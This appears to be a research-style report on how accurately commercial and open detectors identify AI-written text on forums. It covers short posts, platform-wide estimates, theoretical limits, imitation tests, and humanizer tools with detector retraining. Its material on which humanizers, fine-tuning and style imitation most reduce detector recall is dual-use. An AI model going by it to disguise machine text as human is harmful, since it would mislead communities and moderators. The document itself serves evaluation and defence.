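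In September 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, ran a test using private writing samples, which avoid the problem of remembered answers. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors at recognising AI prose in this test.

The documents in Desai and colleagues' collection averaged 751 words, which is long for a post on most forums, so the detectors' accuracy on them may not apply to a three-sentence reply. The detectors can also often name the company behind an AI text, and sometimes the person behind a human one, which raises other problems for communities.

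### Pangram's own figures, and outside checks on them

Pangram (2026) announced version 4 in July, promising better results on short passages, AI-assisted writing and humanized text. According to the company's published error rates, reported by Kharisma in *Pangram 4 review* (2026), Pangram 4 wrongly flags 0.0041% of human documents, about one in 24,000. It misses 0.34% of AI documents, while Pangram 3 missed 1.99% on the same data. The false positive rate applies to long English texts in complete sentences. In Urdu, Pangram 4 misses 5.3% of AI text. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the model card for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations and reference sections as outside the detector's scope, and says that text extracted from PDF files may cause errors. A translated forum answer that ends with a list of links therefore differs from the texts behind the one-in-24,000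 figure.

Outside tests broadly support the claim that Pangram rarely flags old human text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, using at most 750 words of each, and the detector flagged two. This is consistent with the company's published false positive rate, which would produce about one. But the same detector caught only 71% of the AI texts in a non-English benchmark.

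*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both tools had very low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. Counting "mixed" as well made Pangram's rate much higher. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" labels and also accepted less confident verdicts. Anyone who treats a "mixed" result as a finding of AI use will therefore wrongly flag human writing much more often than the advertised rate suggests.

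In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, VeryFinePrint (2026), a moderator, describes turning to Pangram because unlabelled AI books were flooding a small romance-reading community. Pangram found no AI in a large number of stories posted on RoyalRoad, a web fiction site, before ChatGPT was released. The moderator cautioned that a detector might have memorised human texts from its training data and would then do better on them than on new writing.

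Much of the evidence in this area comes from tests on old human texts, which researchers use because nobody can dispute that a person wrote them. Developers train detectors on old texts for the same reason. But people now write about new subjects, and may have picked up habits from the AI text they read. A detector could be almost perfect on human-written blog posts from 2015 and noticeably worse on those from this year, and tests on old text wouldn't reveal the difference.

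*Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged 44% of Herman Melville's novel as AI when the text was scanned in blocks. This is hard to reconcile with Jabarian and Imas's test, in which Pangram flagged none of 1,000 excerpts from old novels at a threshold of 0.5. A consultant's scan of a single book can't establish an error rate, and the larger test deserves far more weight. If Brinsa's result is right, though, it suggests that false positives may cluster, so that a writer with an unusual style could trigger them repeatedly while nearly everyone else never does.

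Some of these tests are not fully independent of Pangram, whose sales depend on its reputation for accuracy. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the company has partnerships with Substack, the news-rating company NewsGuard and a content-moderation firm. Bradley Emi, a co-author of the paper by Desai and colleagues, is Pangram's co-founder and chief technology officer. Another co-author worked on the Pangram 4 technical report, and Pangram gave the project credits for its detector. A third co-author works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. However, the paper's main finding does little to promote Pangram, since it shows that customers can get similar accuracy from general-purpose models for less money. Jabarian and Imas declared no conflicts of interest.

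### Flags on recent academic writing

The most striking contrary figures come from Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They took 642 abstracts of published papers in four fields, some from 2013–2015 and some from 2023–2025, and scored them with Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero at a threshold of 0.5. Neither tool flagged any of the 306 older abstracts. Of the 336 recent ones, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%, with large differences between fields:

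| Field, 2023–2025 | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% |

Karr and colleagues call figures such as 14.9% flag rates rather than false positive rates, because researchers could have used chatbots to write or polish abstracts after 2022 and nobody recorded whether they did. Anywhere from none to all of the flags could be correct, so the 14.9% figure does not show that Pangram's claim of one error in many thousands is wrong.

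The older abstracts make it unlikely that most of the flags are errors. None of the 306 older texts was flagged, so the false positive rate for abstracts of that period is probably below 1%. All 50 of Pangram's flags on the recent abstracts could be false only if human academic prose had become far more machine-like within ten years, and real AI use is a simpler explanation. But AI use alone doesn't explain why the detectors flagged theology abstracts more than twice as often as computer science abstracts, since one might expect computer scientists to use chatbots at least as much as theologians. Karr and colleagues found that texts with many long words and much academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores, which could account for part of the gap. However, their analysis combined originals and AI rewrites, so it doesn't show that such vocabulary causes false positives in human writing.

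The study also included AI rewrites of every abstract. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote a new abstract from the body of a recent article, Pangram missed 2.7% and GPTZero 14.9%. When Gemini reworked the existing abstract, Pangram flagged 80% of the results and GPTZero 49%. Karr and colleagues describe this as honest editing that detectors penalise. That description goes too far, because the prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, not just correct its grammar. Desai and colleagues would count all of those rewrites as AI prose, so the 80% could equally be counted as good recall.

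In Karr and colleagues' test, the detectors did much worse on humanized text. After a tool called Undetectable AI had rewritten the AI abstracts, Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of them. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram had missed at most 5% of humanized text in any genre. The two tests used different humanizers, versions of Pangram and kinds of text, any of which might explain the gap. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanized abstracts still made scientific sense. Even so, a buyer who reads that a detector is "robust to humanizers" needs to know which humanizers it was tested on.

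### Free tools and the price of good ones

A volunteer-run forum is more likely to use a free detector, and RoBERTa isn't the only free one that performs far worse than paid detectors. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram's open model flagged 1,593 of the 20,100 pages from before 2022, or about 8%, while the paid Pangram 4 flagged two. The open model also caught only 36% of the non-English AI texts, about half as many as Pangram 4.

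Prompting a cheap chatbot to detect AI text is no safer. Karr and colleagues asked GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge the same abstracts, and it flagged 47% of those from 2013–2015 as AI-written. Even DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a recent model with freely downloadable weights, wrongly flagged 14% of the fully human texts in Desai and colleagues' smaller sample. The better open models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, flagged only about 1% of the human texts and caught 95% of the fully AI texts, but they are too large for most volunteers to run at home.

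Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1, which charges five cents per 100 words. Pangram's prices in 2025, as listed by Jabarian and Imas, were equivalent to about half a cent per 100 words. The difference between Sol and Pangram would be much smaller on a forum. If posts averaged 80 words and Pangram charged in proportion, checking 1,000 of them would cost about $40. Sol's cost would fall proportionally less, because the prompt is just as long for a short post and the written explanation is nearly the same.

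## Are detectors accurate on short, informal posts?

Detectors are less reliable on very short posts, and below about 50 words some wrongly flag a large share of human writing. Informal language also causes errors, but training detectors on social media text can largely fix this. Detection can fail even on much longer posts if the AI text matches the style of the forum's users. Researchers still use detectors to estimate how much of Reddit or LinkedIn is AI-written, because an estimate across many posts can allow for errors that would be unacceptable when judging one person.

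### Why a short post gives a noisy score

One word is weak evidence of who wrote a text, since people often use predictable words and language models sometimes choose odd ones. A statistical detector averages over all the words, and the average gets steadier as the text gets longer. If single words typically vary by σ around their mean, the average of n words typically varies by

typical error = σ / √n

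Halving the error therefore takes four times as many words.

In an invented example, a detector uses a language model to score how unlikely each word is. Human writing averages 3, AI writing averages 2, and the scores of single words vary by 3 in both. The detector flags any post that averages below 2.3. The last column shows recall if the moderator instead sets a separate threshold for each post length, so that exactly 1% of human posts are flagged.

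| Words in the post | Typical error | Human posts flagged | AI posts flagged | AI posts flagged at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.60 | 12% | 69% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 1% | 84% | 84% |
| 400 | 0.15 | almost 0% | 98% | almost 100% |

A threshold that works well on 100-word posts flags 12% of human authors as AI on 25-word posts. With a corrected threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer of them but misses three-quarters of the AI posts.

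Neighbouring words depend on each other, so 100 words give a detector less evidence than 100 independent measurements would. Some people also write more predictably than others at any length. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) gives a formula for the minimum length a detector needs, with a correction for the dependence between words. According to the same paper, the average human score can also shift with length. If it does, a fixed threshold may flag fewer people than expected and miss more AI text.

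### Tests on short text

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that detectors can miss more AI texts or wrongly flag more human texts when the texts are short, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts. On 50-word texts, Fast-DetectGPT still flagged only 1% of the human texts, but its recall (the share of AI texts it caught) fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR's recall rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. Binoculars was stable at every length tested.

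Binoculars does much worse on even shorter texts. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, compared four detectors before choosing one for a survey of websites. Binoculars wrongly flagged 35% of human texts of 1–10 words and 18% of those of 11–50 words, but was nearly perfect above 50 words. Pangram 3 still separated human from AI text at the shortest lengths, though by a smaller margin. These figures are rough because the comparison used only 20 human and 20 AI texts at each length. They fit Jabarian and Imas's results for passages under 50 words, where Pangram and GPTZero flagged few human texts but missed more AI ones.

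In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the human-written texts that a detector wrongly flagged as AI averaged 221 words, while those it correctly cleared averaged 421. The most common length among the flagged texts was 34 words, about the length of an ordinary forum comment.

Setting a separate threshold for short texts reduces false positives. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested this on Kazakh text with a classifier that flagged 27% of 50-word human passages at its default threshold of 0.5. A threshold chosen using full-length human passages lowered that to 5.6%, and one chosen using 50-word passages lowered it to 1.5%, with recall on 50-word AI excerpts still at 79%. *How Short Is Too Short?* proposes that a detector also report "not enough text" when a text is so short that recall would be too low to be useful.

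### Informal language

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, built a trained classifier called OSM-Det for Medium articles, Quora answers and Reddit comments. To find out whether it needed examples from those sites, they also trained a version on existing public datasets alone. These are the two versions' accuracies:

| Test texts from | Public datasets only | With social media examples |
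|---|---|---|
| Medium | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Quora | 68.4% | 99.9% |
| Reddit | 63.1% | 98.4% |

The extra examples made little difference on Medium because its articles resemble the essays and news stories in public datasets. On Reddit, they turned a nearly useless detector into a good one. OSM-Det's accuracy was about 94% on texts under 150 characters and above 98% on longer ones, but the test favoured it because the AI texts came from the same prompts and models as its training examples.

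*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that accuracy rose with message length for every detector tested. Accuracy varied little between platforms, and the small differences may also be due to message length, since Reddit messages, for instance, are longer than Telegram messages.

### Tweets from ordinary and fine-tuned models

Most tests use AI text in a chatbot's default style. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) also tested text from models that were fine-tuned (trained further) to write like social media users. The human texts were 11,000 tweets from before March 2022 on eleven divisive topics, including abortion, Brexit and climate change. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small Llama models) and fine-tuned versions of each produced 505,159 AI tweets. Some were rewrites or variations of a real tweet, and others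 were new tweets based on a description of a real tweet's topic and stance.

Dawkins and colleagues tested detection under two sets of conditions. In the idealised one, the detector had been trained on labelled tweets from the same model it was tested on. In the other, they used off-the-shelf detectors, as a moderator would. The table gives accuracy on tweets written from a description, using the harder to detect of two fine-tuned versions in each case. Humans wrote half the tweets in each test, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

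| Generator | Idealised classifier | GPTZero, off the shelf | Binoculars, off the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 94.5% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 71.6% | 49.4% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 80.3% | 49.9% | 56.5% |

No off-the-shelf detector exceeded 61% on any fine-tuned model, and Binoculars reached 61% on only one fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. People also did poorly, correctly judging 54% of tweets when the AI-written ones came from fine-tuned GPT-4o.

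So a tweet can contain enough evidence for a good detector if the model writes in its usual style. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of that difference. In the invented example above, moving the AI average from 2 to 2.5 would halve the gap between human and AI writing, and a detector would then need four times as many words to be equally accurate.

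Training on similar text was only a partial remedy. Classifiers trained on tweets from the ordinary models were right 50–56% of the time on tweets from the fine-tuned ones. Classifiers lost accuracy even when they were trained on tweets from a close relative of the generator, fine-tuned in the same way on a different amount of the same data. In one case, accuracy fell from 86% to 78%. A forum can't expect to have examples from a model that somebody has fine-tuned privately.

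The results for ordinary models are more relevant to a member who pastes in an answer from ChatGPT, while the results for fine-tuned models apply more to organised influence campaigns. Accuracy on ordinary models also depends on the task. GPTZero's accuracy fell to between 62% and 78% when GPT-4o reworked a real person's tweet instead of writing one from a description. Dawkins and colleagues didn't test Pangram or any general-purpose model as a detector, and today's best tools might do better.

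### Calibrating a detector on Reddit

Longer posts can also be hard to classify. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) studied whether people had stopped asking strangers for advice. The number of posts in advice communities had not fallen, but AI posts might have been replacing human ones. To check, they needed to know how Fast-DetectGPT scores AI text on Reddit.

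They excluded everything under 200 characters, roughly 35 words, as too short to score reliably. This removed more than half of the comments in advice communities and nearly three-quarters of those in hobby communities. They then took 300 real posts from before ChatGPT and had four models write a new post for each title and a reply to each post. They compared the scores of these AI texts with the scores of human texts also from before ChatGPT. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

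| Generator | Posts, Fast-DetectGPT | Comments, Fast-DetectGPT | Comments, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

In comments, Fast-DetectGPT could reliably detect only GPT-4o. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore rescored the comments with Binoculars, which also detected Claude Sonnet 4 well enough to be usable, but not the other two models.

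The prompt asked for AI comments of 120 to 300 words and posts of 250 to 450, so the comments weren't especially short. Missing context may partly explain the result. A reply picks up words from the post above it, and a detector given only the reply may assign those words a low probability, much as the unusual prompt misled the perplexity test on the capybara story. Fast-DetectGPT also used a scoring model from 2021.

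### Estimating how much of a platform is AI-written

The simplest way to estimate the AI share of a platform is to run a detector on a large sample of posts and count the flags. That count includes some human posts and leaves out some AI posts. If the two error rates are known, a short formula corrects for both:

AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Sun and colleagues ran OSM-Det on about 2.4 million texts from January 2022 to October 2024 (July 2024 for Reddit). The share flagged as AI rose from 1.77% to 37.03% on Medium and from 1.31% to 2.45% on Reddit. On Quora, it rose from 2.06% to a peak of 38.95% in August 2023, then fell to about 20% by autumn 2024. Some of the AI examples used to train OSM-Det were human posts polished by a model, so the flagged texts probably include AI-assisted writing.

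These are uncorrected flag rates. OSM-Det's false positive rate was 1.82% on Medium and 1.70% on Reddit. Assuming a recall of 95%, the formula gives an AI share of about 38% for Medium, close to the raw figure, but only 0.8% for Reddit, a third of the raw figure. Before ChatGPT, OSM-Det flagged about 1.3% of Reddit comments, which is below its measured false positive rate. Using 1.3% as the false positive rate raises the Reddit estimate to 1.2%. Medium clearly changed a lot, but the apparent rise on Reddit is so small that a slight change in how people write could account for much of it.

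Texts from before ChatGPT are therefore a valuable baseline. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) surveyed almost half a million web pages, including some from before ChatGPT's release. Without those older pages, the survey's raw flag rates would be misleading, because it used Open Pangram, the free model that flagged about 8% of pre-2022 pages in a separate test.

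To try to limit false positives, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, kept only comments with at least 250 tokens, which left 9 million of the 38 million they had collected from 51 large Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. They counted a comment as AI-generated only if Fast-DetectGPT gave it a probability of at least 0.99. AI text was rare overall, but its share reached 6.3% in r/askscience in July 2023 and 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023. In r/politics it never exceeded 1.3%.

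La Cava and colleagues call their estimate very conservative, and it doubled when they lowered the threshold to 0.95. Fast-DetectGPT's poor results on comments from most models in Ibrahim and Zaki's calibration also suggest that it missed a lot of AI text. But some of its flags may be wrong even at 0.99. It flagged r/teenagers comments from before ChatGPT existed, which La Cava and colleagues found to be repetitive and unpunctuated. They attribute these comments to earlier text generators, but teenagers repeating themselves seems at least as likely, since repetition makes text predictable. If teenagers did write them, that would cast doubt on the 8.5% peak in the same community.

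The most recent figures come from people's browsing. In July 2026 Pangram published results from 1,002,627 posts that users of its browser extension had scrolled past and agreed to share. According to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*, the company left out anything under 50 words because its detector needs more text than that. The results varied widely:

| Posts that users saw | Flagged as AI |
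|---|---|
| LinkedIn, over 250 words | just over 40% |
| X, long articles | 23.9%, plus 22.9% mixed or AI-assisted |
| Reddit, all | 4.4% |
| Reddit, top-level posts | 11.6% |

Replies made up 72% of the Reddit sample, and Pangram classified 98.1% of them as human.

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, says in 404 Media's report *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that the company's detector wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. If the rate on social media were 100 times higher, the LinkedIn figure would hardly change, but false positives could make up half of the small share of Reddit replies flagged as AI. Spero also considers the results a lower bound, because people who install an AI detector probably avoid AI posts. That is plausible, but the users chose to take part and Pangram sells detectors.

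On most platforms, longer posts were more likely to be flagged. Chatbots are wordy, and few people would use one to write a one-line reply, which probably explains much of this pattern. But a detector that misses more AI text in short posts would produce the same pattern. Length doesn't explain the gap between Reddit's posts and replies, since top-level posts were still about five times as likely as replies to be AI after Pangram controlled for length.

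All these estimates leave out the shortest posts, so nobody knows what share of one-line comments is written with AI. Dolezal and colleagues found that about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, but they too left out short text, using only paragraphs of at least 100 words.

### Many posts or one

Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them written by AI, and uses a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. The detector flags 900 AI posts and 180 human ones, or 10.8% of the total. The formula estimates the AI share as (10.8 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 10%, which is the true share. The 180 human posts don't distort the estimate because the formula corrects for the false positive rate. But the formula can't identify which flagged posts are human, so a moderator who removed every flagged post would remove all 180.

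The correction works only if the error rates were measured on similar posts and haven't changed since. Ibrahim and Zaki relied on a weaker assumption. They compared how the average score changed in advice communities and in hobby communities, so any error that was constant over time cancelled out. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the average score for posts fell in both groups, but by 0.053 less in the advice communities. Posts by GPT-4o scored 2.48 higher than human posts in the calibration, and dividing 0.053 by 2.48 gives an extra AI share of 2.1 percentage points. With GLM-5.2, the hardest model to detect, the same calculation gives 3.4 points. Comments showed no sign of extra AI text in the advice communities, at least from models the detectors could recognise.

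Averaging over thousands of posts reduces noise, just as averaging over more words does. A moderator judging a single 30-word comment can't do this, but can get more evidence by combining many posts from the same account. Ibrahim and Zaki had scores for nearly half a million posts and comments but did not use them to label any post, author or community as AI.

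## Will better models or deliberate rewriting make detection impossible?

Detection becomes impossible only if AI text becomes statistically the same as human text, and the leading chatbots are still far from that because training them to be helpful leaves a recognisable style. Deliberate disguise is a bigger problem for detectors. In a 2026 test, three commercial detectors caught nearly all plainly prompted AI text but missed 10–18% of the texts in which a model imitated a particular author. Tools that rewrite AI text have at times lowered recall much further, though retraining the detectors restores some of it.

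### The impossibility argument

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues argued that as models write more like people, even the best possible detector gets closer to guessing. The argument applies to every detector because it depends only on how much human and AI text differ, as measured by total variation distance (TV).

Suppose a forum has only three kinds of post, in these invented proportions:

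| Kind of post | Written by people | Written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | 50% | 20% |
| Neutral | 30% | 30% |
| Polished | 20% | 50% |

A detector that flags every polished post catches 50% of the AI posts and wrongly flags 20% of the human ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. No other rule gives a wider gap, so the TV is 0.3. For real text, the definition covers every possible set A of texts:

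TV = the largest value, over all sets A, of Pr(an AI text is in A) − Pr(a human text is in A)

TV is 0 if people and the model produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

The texts that a detector flags are also a set, so the gap between its recall and its false positive rate can't exceed TV. At any threshold,

recall ≤ false positive rate + TV

This puts a ceiling on AUROC, which is the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false positive rate. The highest curve that the inequality allows starts at TV, rises in a straight line to 1 when the false positive rate reaches 1 − TV, and stays there. The area under the sloping part is (1 − TV)(1 + TV)/2, and the area under the flat part is TV. Adding them gives

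AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

At a TV of 0.1, any detector that wrongly flags 1% of human posts must miss at least 89% of AI posts. Even the best possible detector can fall short of the ceiling. On the invented forum, the ceiling is 0.755, but the best possible detector scores 0.695.

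### Many posts from one account

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound applies to a single text, while a moderator can often collect more, for example from a Twitter account that may be a bot. A slight difference between human and AI text becomes easier to detect over many posts, just as a slight bias in a coin becomes easier to detect over many tosses. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, likewise finds the impossibility result too pessimistic because it ignores the number of texts and their length.

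To see how fast the evidence adds up, take the set A that gives the widest gap. A human post falls in A with some probability p, and an AI post with probability p + TV. The moderator collects n independent posts from an account, works out what share of them fall in A, and flags the account if the share is above the halfway point, p + TV/2. A mistake then requires the share to miss its expected value by at least TV/2. For independent posts, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) limits the probability of missing by t or more in one direction to exp(−2nt²). Setting t to TV/2 gives

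each error rate ≤ exp(−nTV²/2)

With a TV of 0.1 and 1,000 posts, the formula guarantees an error rate of at most exp(−5), or about 0.7%. So a moderator can still identify a bot from 1,000 posts even when single posts are nearly impossible to judge. With 100 posts, the formula only guarantees an error rate below 61%, which is useless. To guarantee that both error rates are at most 1%, a moderator needs 922 posts at a TV of 0.1, 37 at 0.5 and 12 at 0.9.

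In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. That gain is suspiciously large, because a second independent text would raise 0.73 only to about 0.81 if the classifier's scores were normally distributed. One possible explanation is that the same texts appeared in both the training pairs and the test pairs.

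The mathematics of the reply is sound for independent posts from a single source, but these are strong assumptions. A person's posts are rarely independent, because they share topics and habits, and replies in one thread borrow words from each other. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to related posts, using ρ to measure how strongly each post depends on the earlier ones in its group. If an account's posts come in threads of ten and ρ is 0.1, the formula in their proof requires 104 posts at a TV of 0.5, instead of 37. At a TV of 0.1, the formula gives no guarantee for any number of threads, because the dependence term of 0.09 exceeds the available margin of 0.05. Their statement that detection is possible for any difference above zero therefore requires weak dependence.

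The proof also treats a human account as a random sample of everybody's writing, although it contains only one person's. Suppose 40% of human posts and 50% of AI posts fall in A, so the cut-off is 45%. If a member has an unusually tidy style and half of their posts fall in A, the test would wrongly flag them about 99.9% of the time after 1,000 posts, and collecting more posts would make this error more likely.

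If a member writes half of their posts and a chatbot writes the rest, the expected share falls exactly on the cut-off, so the verdict is equally likely to go either way, however many posts the moderator checks. The moderator also still has to find A, the set of texts that best separates human from chatbot writing. The definition of TV guarantees that such a set exists, but nobody has a list of the texts in it.

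### Are models getting closer to human writing?

The impossibility argument matters in practice only if TV is small. Recall can't exceed the false positive rate by more than TV, so the difference between the two in a detector test is a minimum value for TV. In the December 2026 test by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI texts and flagged 0.01% of English human texts, so TV is about 0.97 or more for documents like those. It will be lower for short posts, which contain less evidence. Even so, when Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write like Twitter users, their best-case classifier was still right 71.6% of the time, which implies a TV of at least 0.43 for single tweets.

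The large gap is partly due to how companies build chatbots. They first train a base model to predict the next word of a huge collection of mostly human text, which pushes it towards human writing. They then train it further to give answers that people rate as helpful, a step called post-training. Chakraborty and colleagues noted in 2023 that many uses of language models call for good text that meets the user's needs, not text that passes as human. A tool that helps people with moderate English could write better than they do, so its text would differ from theirs.

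Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, measured the effect of post-training. They had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same openings of human texts in five genres, including news, fiction and college essays. To keep length from affecting the result, they used only continuations within 20% of the human original's length.

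| Continuations flagged as AI | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 9.2% | 98.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.9% | 84.5% |

These figures exaggerate how human the base models' text is. Detectors may miss it partly because they weren't trained on similar text. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), a paper from Pangram's developer, says that base models were left out of the training data because their output is worse and few people use it. But Anand and colleagues also compared the texts, without using a detector, with a large collection of public writing from before 2023. In all five genres, the base models' text had more word-for-word overlap with that collection than the post-trained models' text did.

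Other comparisons of base and post-trained models suggest the same. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measured the gap between how predictable a model's own text is to it and how predictable professional writers' text is. Post-training significantly widened this gap in at least 18 of 22 combinations of model family and dataset. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the base model Llama 3.1 came closest overall to the style of human writing in English. The style of an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was further from human writing, particularly in fiction.

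The major companies' models also write differently from each other. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the company behind each text without giving them a list to choose from. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The TV between any two of these companies' texts must therefore be above 0.9. TV behaves like a distance, so two companies' texts that far apart can't both be within 0.45 of human writing, which means at most one of the three companies could be that close.

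Some of the newest open models have come to write more like other chatbots rather than more like people. In the same test, the three strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues think this fits reports that some developers train their models on rivals' output.

Some evidence suggests that the gap between human and AI text is narrowing. Yuan and colleagues found text from the newest generators somewhat harder to classify, even for recent detectors. People could also narrow the gap by picking up phrases from chatbots. Geng and Poibeau expect it to shrink for both reasons but not to disappear. They also suggest that the two sides in this debate disagree more about how much people will edit AI text and where others will use detectors than about mathematics.

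A company could train a chatbot to write like ordinary people, and the results for base models suggest that this would make detection harder. A model can also write more like a person when a user asks it to, so TV varies even for one model.

### Epoch AI's imitation test

Epoch AI measured the effect of such a request. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, five each from 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. All were published before 2022, and Epoch AI checked each against an archived copy of its source.

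Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each wrote two passages for every author. One imitated the author's style, and the other answered a prompt of a few words on the same topic. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain passages. Epoch AI removed titles and headings, which might have revealed which texts were AI-written, and ran Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai at their default settings.

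| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| – blog posts | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| – fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| – scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The plain passages and the imitations covered the same topics and came from the same models, so the style must have caused the extra misses. The effect was greatest in scientific writing, where each detector missed roughly a quarter or more of the imitations. Scientists follow strict conventions, which may leave less room for the habits that distinguish a person from a chatbot. Fiction was the easiest genre for all three detectors, although 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction.

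Miss rates also varied with the model that wrote the imitations. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations but 5% of Claude's and GPT-5.5's. Originality.ai missed GPT-5.5's most often, at 27%. The worst single result was Pangram's on Gemini's scientific imitations, where it missed 16 of 33. These differences are imprecise because each group has so few passages. Even for the overall miss rates, the 90% intervals run from roughly 8% to 22%.

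Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed", meaning part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted that label as a miss because a model had written the whole passage. Counting it as a detection lowers Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. Neither tool labelled any of the human passages "mixed", so this change would not have added any false positives in this test. It could add many on recent writing, where people do combine their own text with a model's.

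For a forum, the results are fairly reassuring about members who paste in long chatbot answers, but less so about anyone who tries to disguise the text. The imitated authors were well known, so their work was probably in the models' training data, and the models might imitate an ordinary forum member less well. However, Epoch AI tested only imitation, not hand editing or rewriting tools.

### Humanizers and retraining

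Paraphrasing tools and humanizers have affected detectors more than imitation did in Epoch AI's test. In 2023, Chakraborty and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered the performance of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector by about 15%, although the detector still did better on longer texts.

In *DAMAGE*, Masrour and colleagues surveyed 19 paraphrasers and humanizers. The worst produced nonsense, including invented citations and strings of question marks. Even the best usually made the writing worse. When asked to pick the more fluent version of a passage, GPT-4o chose the rewrite only 26% of the time for the best group of tools and 3% for the worst.

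They then tested detectors on student essays, using rewrites from the best tools. They also retrained their own classifier on humanized text, which made up less than 1% of its training data. They ran both human and AI documents through the tools and kept the original labels, so that the classifier would learn to ignore the rewriting instead of treating it as a sign of AI. These are the results at each detector's default threshold:

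| Detector | AI essays caught | Humanized AI essays caught | Human essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| Pangram's classifier, before retraining | 100% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| Pangram's classifier, after retraining | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

Retraining seems to have recovered nearly all of the lost recall, raising it from 73.1% to 97.5%, but the retrained classifier also flagged more than twelve times as many human essays. Much of the apparent gain comes from flagging more text overall. With each version's threshold set to flag 5% of human essays, recall on humanized text was 95.7% before retraining and 98.3% after. That still cuts the misses by more than half, but it is a much smaller gain. When Masrour and colleagues trained on output from all the humanizers, including the bad ones, the false positive rate rose to 6%.

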